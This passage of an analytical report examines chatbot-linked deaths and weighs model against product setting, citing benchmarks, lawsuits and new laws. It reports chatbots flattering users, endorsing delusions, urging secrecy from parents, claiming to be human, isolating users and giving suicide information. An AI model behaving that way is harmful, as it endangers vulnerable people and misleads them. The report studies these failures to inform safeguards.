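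GPT-4o's popularity is a weaker explanation for Wan's case. If her parents are right that she was using the model in the winter of 2025–26, she was one of a small minority who still did. But the people who kept choosing GPT-4o were often those who liked its warmth most, so they may already have been more attached to a chatbot than the average user.

### Why the timing can't separate memory from the model

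OpenAI gave paying users the wider memory two weeks before it released the flattering update. Adam's case predates both, apart from his last day or so. For someone who became unwell in May, the dates fit either explanation. The update also included changes to memory, so it was not purely a change to the model. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but reports no evidence that it does so broadly.

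The number of users was also growing quickly. OpenAI's first post on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports 500 million people a week, and the lawyers' memorandum cites more than 700 million by August. With 40% more users, we should expect more deaths among them even if the product hadn't changed.

OpenAI could use data that only it has to partly separate these explanations, because paying users got the wider memory almost eight weeks before free users did. Suppose conversations with signs of delusion rose over those weeks by 6 per 100,000 paying users and by 2 per 100,000 free users. A change to the model that reached both groups could explain a rise of 2 in each, and the extra 4 among paying users would suggest that memory contributed. The comparison would need some adjustment because people who pay probably talk to ChatGPT more, but it would be far more informative than the dates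 of a few deaths.

### Different models in the same setting

Researchers can also hold the setting fixed and change the model. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,300 scenes for *CompanionSafe*, each with an invented user, a companion character suited to that user, and a situation that invited some harmful behaviour, such as manipulation or encouraging self-harm. Ten models then played the same characters, while another model played the user and pushed for the harmful behaviour. The table shows how often five of the ten models produced it.

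| Model playing the companion | After one exchange | After seven exchanges | Average over four lengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 39.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 49.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 57.9% | 43.2% |

The worst model failed eleven times as often as the best while playing the same characters in the same scenes, which is strong evidence that the model matters a lot. The rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because the simulated user was trying to cause a failure. Failures were also more common in longer conversations. The average failure rate across all ten models rose from 9.8% after one exchange to 28.1% after seven.

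In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations instead. They took 589 passages from 18 of the chat logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues had studied, gave each model a passage cut off after one of the user's messages, and had it write the next reply. GPT-4o's replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, 50.3% of the time, compared with 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4.

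GPT-4o was worse than both its predecessor and the much later GPT-5.4, as the model explanation predicts. But GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released after GPT-4o, did about as badly, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1% on the same passages, so GPT-4o was not unusually bad for its time. The cluster of GPT-4o cases is probably due at least as much to the model's very large number of users as to its faults.

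### The same model in different settings

In the replay experiment, GPT-4o did much better than the chatbots had in the original conversations, where 86.2% of replies showed delusional behaviour, even though GPT-4o had written most of those replies too. Much of the gap probably arose because the researchers had picked passages that contained bad replies. But the replay also lacked ChatGPT's hidden instructions and memory, either of which could have made the original replies worse. Adding more of the earlier conversation clearly made replies worse. With 350 extra messages before a passage, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

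In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) varied both the model and the setting in one experiment. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ordinary ChatGPT interface and through the API, which developers use to build a model into their own software. A third model played a user drawn to conspiracies, grand delusions or pseudoscience, and research assistants graded the replies for sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice.

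In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much of this behaviour as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much as it did in ChatGPT. It also referred users to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API.

This result is awkward for the lawsuits because it suggests that ChatGPT made GPT-4o safer than it was by itself. However, the researchers used temporary chats, which lack memory, the feature the lawyers blame most. They also ran only 56 conversations of 20 turns and relied on OpenAI's word that the API and ChatGPT used the same underlying models.

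For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, and the model behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT. If the same change of setting helps one model and hurts another, the share of the harm due to the setting depends on the model.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour can change greatly while its name stays the same. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times more bad behaviour than good through the API. In October, it showed far more good than bad through the same API. A test run months after a death may therefore involve a different model from the one the person used, even if the name is the same. Lawyers and researchers would need the exact version from the day of the conversation.

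### How much the persona matters

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* reports one of the few direct tests of persona. The researchers held 960 conversations of 20 turns between finished products and six invented users who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. They tested three characters on Character.AI, all running on the same model. The table shows how often an automated judge found at least five harmful behaviours in a conversation.

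| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours |
| --- | --- |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The bully's and best friend's rates were less than two points apart, even though two such different characters should behave very differently. The therapist did worst, but with 120 conversations per character, even that gap could be chance. So personality made little difference compared with what the three characters shared, including the model and any instructions Character.AI adds to every character. The researchers could not separate the effects of the model from those of the instructions, and they had no way to test the model without a character.

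Among the general assistants, only Grok had a rate close to the companion apps'. It usually recognised that the user was in danger, so better detection alone would not have fixed its replies. The ranking of the other assistants is somewhat uncertain, because the judge was an OpenAI model and may have scored replies like its own more favourably.

In more general tests of role play, *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that giving models a persona made them more willing to follow harmful requests at first. As the conversations continued, the models refused more often and behaved more as they did without a persona, which is the opposite of safeguard decay. The likely reason is that the persona's influence faded, whereas in Zane's chats the persona kept growing because both he and ChatGPT added to it. The users in the tests were also making harmful requests rather than confiding in a friend.

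Instructions can help as well. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) wrote ten messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, delusions, mania or similar symptoms. Sixteen human therapists answered appropriately 93% of the time. Detailed instructions on how a good therapist behaves dramatically improved the answers of GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 models, so a company that writes careless instructions is giving up an easy gain. Even with the detailed instructions, though, the models answered appropriately less than 80% of the time.

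Five commercial chatbots offered for therapy or wellbeing answered only about half of the messages appropriately. GPT-4o, which isn't sold as a therapist, did better. The researchers could neither see nor change the commercial bots' instructions, and those bots may have run on weaker models, so the comparison doesn't show whether the setting or the model caused the difference. Each bot also received only ten messages, too few for a precise score.

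### Are newer models safer?

OpenAI's newer models do better in the same conversations. In the replayed chats, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of replies where that was called for, compared with 25.0% in the originals. In the crisis test, GPT-5.5 also did better when the danger was more explicit. It showed at least five harmful behaviours in 23.3% of conversations when the simulated user was thinking about suicide and in 10.0% when the user was planning it. Grok 4.3's rate rose from 65% to 100%.

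Grok's result suggests that newer models are not necessarily safer. Moore, Mock and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's age or size and its behaviour across the whole set. Among Anthropic's models, the larger Claude Opus 4.7 formed a personal bond with the user, for example by expressing romantic feelings, about twice as often as the small Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%). Models seem to become safer when companies work on these particular behaviours, and not automatically as they become more capable.

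Deaths linked to ChatGPT did not stop after February 2026, as they should have if GPT-4o had been the whole problem. Mathias Habib died in April. The rate may well have fallen, and one case can't show that it stayed the same. But his death does suggest that a much better model can still fail someone when the product has a billion users and no way to bring in another person.

### Where the distinction breaks down

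The setting and the model partly overlap, because users' reactions can shape a chatbot's replies through either one. Chai used engagement data to choose among its model's replies, which was part of the setting. OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks to train GPT-4o, which changed the model itself. Someone reading an overly agreeable reply can't tell which of these produced it.

The same is true of personas. A company can write "be warm and friendly" in the hidden instructions or train the model to be warm without them. OpenAI has done both. It says users' fondness for GPT-4o shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it lets people choose a "Friendly" style from a menu.

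Even a chatbot with no assigned character has a persona, because it is trained to write as a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models often drift away from this persona when an emotionally vulnerable user confides in them. In one test conversation, the user became increasingly isolated, and Qwen3-32B presented itself as the person's only confidant and missed a possible allusion to suicide. With activation capping, which limits how far the model's internal activity can move from its usual range as an assistant, the model instead gently suggested connecting with other people.

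Nobody had written a companion character for Qwen to play, so its drift was a failure of the model. But an intimate conversation triggered the drift, and the product determines how often such conversations happen and how long they last. "Byte" and "Xia" may have developed in a similar way, though nobody has examined what happened inside GPT-4o or Gemini during those chats.

### Who has to fix what

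The line between setting and model is blurred, but drawing it helps identify who can fix a problem. Only the developer of a closed model can retrain it to stop telling teenagers to keep secrets from their parents. The company that runs the product has to check ages, decide what the chatbot stores from past conversations, and alert someone in an emergency, since training can't give a model a person to contact. A safeguard in the product may not fix the model, however. Chai's hotline message, for example, did not make its model's replies safe.

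OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character.AI each controlled both the model and the product when these people died, so none of them can pass responsibility to another company. Chai, by contrast, started from EleutherAI's open model. It couldn't expect EleutherAI to build its crisis handling, but it could retrain the model, and had already done so on fiction.

The split between developer and app maker will matter more if small companies keep building companions on other companies' models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available through the API, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. An app maker could still give GPT-4o a romantic persona and a long memory. When Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o through the API, it almost never referred anyone to help, so the app maker would have to add that protection itself.

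## What companies and lawmakers changed in the setting

Since Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI in October 2024, companies and lawmakers have done the most about access by minors and the least about memory and isolation. OpenAI has published tests of how its models reply to people in crisis, but no known study shows whether an age check, a time limit or a reminder has prevented any harm.

### Keeping minors out

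Character.AI made the most drastic change. On October 29, 2025, after lawsuits and questions from regulators, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters on November 25. It steered them toward tools for making videos and stories, and promised age checks. A 13-year-old who gives her real age can no longer have the kind of conversation Juliana Peralta had with Hero. For children who lie about their age, the restriction works only if the checks catch them, and outsiders don't know how often the checks fail.

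OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers and added protections for them. Its parental controls, launched on September 29, 2025, let a parent link to a teenager's account, block use at certain hours, and switch off voice and memory. In January 2026 it began rolling out age prediction, which applies the teen protections based on account details and behaviour. In August it added ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

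Parental controls help only if a parent knows about them and links the accounts. Age prediction doesn't depend on parents, but it mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. For example, if 100 of 1,000 accounts belonged to minors, and the software flagged 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults, it would miss 10 minors and flag 90 minors and 45 adults. A third of the flagged users would be adults.

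The 45 adults would have to prove their age, for example with a selfie, or accept the restricted version. Proving their age would mean giving up some privacy, and the total loss of privacy would be much greater if a law made all 1,000 users do it. People who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may be especially reluctant to attach their identity to the conversation. Age prediction spares most adults from having to prove their age, but it requires the company to analyse everyone's behaviour.

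*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, calls age verification and blanket bans ineffective ideas carried over from social media. Ambrose prefers better parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The known cases give some reason to doubt that parental controls are enough, since parents can't adjust the settings of an app they have never heard of. Juliana's parents monitored her devices, but her mother didn't recognise Character.AI's name even after reading it in the police report.

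Another objection is that cutting someone off from a companion may cause distress. Sewell died five days after his parents took his phone away, and a girl in New York attempted suicide after her mother cut off the app. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites a Drexel University study that found all six components of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal and relapse, described in teenagers' Reddit posts about companion chatbots. The teenagers had chosen to write about overusing chatbots, so the study shows that some have trouble stopping but not how common this is.

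Character.AI seems to have anticipated the problem. It first limited minors to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit as the deadline approached. Every known minor on the platform lost the same feature on the same schedule, which gave the company a rare chance to collect data. It could have surveyed them before and after, or counted messages about self-harm during the reduction, but it hasn't published any such results. The objection also applies only to children already attached to a chatbot, because turning away new users takes nothing from them.

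In Congress, the best-known proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the day before Character.AI's announcement. It would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026 and sent it to the full Senate, the last recorded step. The House passed a package of child safety measures on June 29, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own that conflict with the House package, which several senators had called "toothless".

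New York's legislature went further in June 2026, passing a bill that would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The bill still needed the governor's signature at that point, although Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) presents the ban as settled.

### Time limits and reminders

Character.AI's two-hour limit applied only to minors and ended with the ban. For adults, companies have mostly relied on reminders to take a break, which users can dismiss. Character.AI announced its reminders in October 2024, and OpenAI added them in August 2025.

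New York's companion law and California's SB 243 both require a reminder every three hours, but they cover different people.

| | New York's companion law | California's SB 243 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force since | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| Products covered | Systems designed to simulate a lasting, human-like relationship | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations |
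| Who gets the three-hour reminder | All users | Users the company knows are minors |
| Content of the reminder | The user is not talking to a human | The chatbot is AI, and the user should take a break |
| Suicide and self-harm | Detect signs of danger and refer users to crisis services | Prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services |
| Who can enforce it | The state attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation, by suing |

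Whether these definitions include general assistants matters a great deal, since seven of the twelve people compared earlier used ChatGPT. New York exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is one of them. California's definition is broader because it depends on what a chatbot can do for someone socially. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to get states to exempt some of their key products from the rules.

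Even where the reminders apply, they would have done little in the known cases. Zane Shamblin's last session began at about 11:35 p.m., so New York's rule would have required a reminder at about 2:35 a.m., after he had spent three hours saying goodbye. California's rule would have required none, because he was 23. He also knew that "Byte" was not human, so a reminder would have given him no new information. Adam Raine allegedly averaged 3.7 hours a day, but possibly across several shorter sessions. Mathias Habib's father describes only a few conversations.

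The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders could hurt lonely users. Someone who turns to a chatbot because nobody else listens may feel even more alone when reminded that nobody is there. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence on how suicidal users react. The objection is stronger against New York's wording than against a suggestion to call a friend, which at least gives the person something to do.

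A company could easily test the effects of these reminders by randomly choosing whether ordinary users see a notice that the chatbot is not human, a suggestion to take a break, or no message, then comparing their mood and how long they keep talking. Lawmakers chose the three-hour interval between reminders without results from such a test.

### Romance and claims to be human

SB 243 also requires a company to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. That standard might not have protected Thongbue Wongbandue, who was having bouts of confusion, because Meta could argue that a reasonable person would have noticed the letters "AI" under Billie's name. The GUARD Act, as introduced, addresses the problem in his case more directly, because it would require companies to stop chatbots from claiming to be human when a user asks, including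 when the user is an adult.

The limits on romance mostly apply to minors. After Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules in August 2025, Meta said that, as interim changes, it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or inappropriate romantic topics with teenagers and would limit teenagers to characters for education and creativity. SB 243 requires measures to keep sexually explicit material from users known to be minors. A Senate bill from July 2026 would ban chatbots from romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

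Such rules would have covered Sewell, but not Pierre, Wongbandue or Jonathan Gavalas, the three adults whose chatbots acted as romantic partners. Many adults enjoy romantic fiction and would reasonably object to a ban. A narrower rule could allow romantic fiction but prohibit a character from telling a user that it is a real person or inviting the user to its apartment.

Closing open-ended chat to minors also did not make Character.AI safe for adults. That restriction was already in place when the service's three personas did very badly in the 2026 test with simulated suicidal users.

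### Hotlines, parents and police

Both state laws require companies to refer people in danger to crisis services. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had already done this for Adam more than 100 times, so a law that required only referrals would have changed little for him. SB 243 also requires companies to prevent harmful content, which is more useful because his parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods. Neither law requires a company to alert another person, even after hundreds of flags on one account.

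From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A rising number could mean better detection, more users in distress, or more false alarms. To find out whether referrals help, researchers would also need to know how many people contacted the crisis service and what happened to them.

OpenAI's alerts to parents are the clearest response to Adam's case, because they don't rely on a suicidal teenager to ask for help. The Florida Attorney General's Office objects that the alerts depend on voluntarily linked accounts and that OpenAI sends them only in "limited situations". Some limit makes sense, since a parent who gets one for every sad message may start ignoring the alerts, and a teenager who expects one may stop confiding in ChatGPT. But OpenAI has not shown publicly how many dangerous conversations the alerts miss.

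In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was considering letting adult users choose someone for ChatGPT to contact in severe cases. This would respect their privacy better than automatically calling relatives. It might have suited Zane, who had friends he could have named before he became ill, but it would probably have been less useful to Sophie Rottenberg, who was hiding her suicidal thoughts from the people close to her.

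After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI changed its guidelines on when to notify the police about possible violence. Its leaders had decided months earlier that the shooter's account did not meet their threshold for a credible or imminent plan. A lower threshold might have led to a report, but it would also send police to the homes of people writing fiction or venting. To judge whether the new threshold is better, outsiders would need to know how many reports OpenAI makes and how many concern real threats.

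### Memory and isolation

Neither state law limits what a chatbot may remember about a user. New York's law mentions memory only in its definition of a companion, which includes retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise later ones. A company covered by the law can still store a user's suspicion as a fact, as in the example of the sister and the opened letter. The main changes to memory have come from OpenAI, which lets parents switch it off on a teenager's linked account and introduced safety summaries in May 2026. Of all the changes, the summaries have the best published numbers, though these all come from OpenAI's own tests.

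The laws also don't prohibit chatbots from advising someone to keep suicidal thoughts from family. The nearest proposal in Congress is the SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026. In Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), Curtis says parents need confidence that AI tools aren't "fostering unhealthy emotional dependence". Dependence is harder to define and measure than advice not to tell a parent, which anyone reading the chat log can recognise.

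Developers could also test for such advice before releasing a product. Florida's complaint cites experiments on chatbots by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark. The chatbots supported dropping out of high school 40% of the time, and 90% of the time they supported a depressed teenager's plan to spend a month in her bedroom without human contact. The complaint doesn't give separate results for ChatGPT, so the figures are weak evidence about OpenAI in particular, but they suggest that chatbots tended to support isolation, a problem that a ban on sexual or violent content would miss.

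### What the states want from OpenAI

State attorneys general are already acting under existing laws, mainly consumer protection statutes, which let them seek penalties for misleading safety claims without first proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Florida also brings claims for negligence and defective design, where causation will matter more.

| Suit | Features of the setting it attacks | What the state asks for |
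| --- | --- | --- |
| Florida, June 1, 2026 | Memory on by default, no age verification, optional parental controls | Warnings about risks, parental consent for data from children under 13, damages, up to $10,000 per willful violation |
| Eight states, October 14, 2026 | Simulated compassion, engagement, weak restrictions on minors | Changes to ChatGPT, stronger protections, penalties and damages |
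| Texas, October 23, 2026 | Claims of human emotion, inadequate age verification | No access for minors, outside approval of new models, penalties |

The suits also blame sycophancy, which comes partly from how OpenAI trained its models. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) describes the remedies the eight states seek, including some that would restrict self-improving AI and are unrelated to these deaths. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) describes Iowa's complaint about missing warnings and restrictions for minors. The Texas allegations come from *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny, which quotes the petition.

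Florida's requests don't match its allegations very well. The state argues that default-on memory draws users into what feels like a personal relationship, but it doesn't specifically ask for the default to be changed. The data protections it seeks would cover only children under 13, and Juliana, the youngest of the people who died, was 13. Florida also requests a broader order against all the unlawful practices in the complaint, which could cover more if a judge agreed.

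Some of Florida's evidence is also weaker than it looks. The state says in its complaint that the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification "whatsoever". OpenAI responded by pointing to its age prediction tool, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. Both statements can be true, because estimating someone's age is different from verifying it. Florida also relies on the month-long trial by MIT and OpenAI, which found a correlation between heavy use and loneliness, but that correlation doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone lonely.

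Texas is seeking the most sweeping remedy, a court order that would block minors from ChatGPT and require a court-appointed evaluator to approve new models (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). Blocking minors, if it worked, would have applied to Adam and Mathias, but it would also take a study tool away from millions of teenagers who use it without harm. Requiring approval of new models would address weaknesses in the model itself, but the evaluator would learn much less about memory or very long sessions without testing the finished product.

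The Texas and Florida suits are not independent. Ashley Keller represents both states, and a long sentence about mass shooters, suicides and addicted minors in the Texas attorney general's press release is nearly identical to one in Florida's complaint. Klibanoff also notes that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was funding Attorney General Ken Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. None of this makes the allegations false, but the Texas suit adds little evidence to what Florida had already alleged.

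OpenAI told the eight states that it had built protections for different ages, including parental controls and break reminders, and that it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". The point about the industry is fair, because five of the twelve people compared earlier used chatbots from other companies, which a court order against OpenAI would not bind.

A separate investigation may produce better evidence than the lawsuits have so far. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The subpoena demands records on ChatGPT's sycophancy, its treatment of minors and older people, and how OpenAI keeps users engaged. If OpenAI has tested whether break reminders or parental alerts work, those records could include the results.
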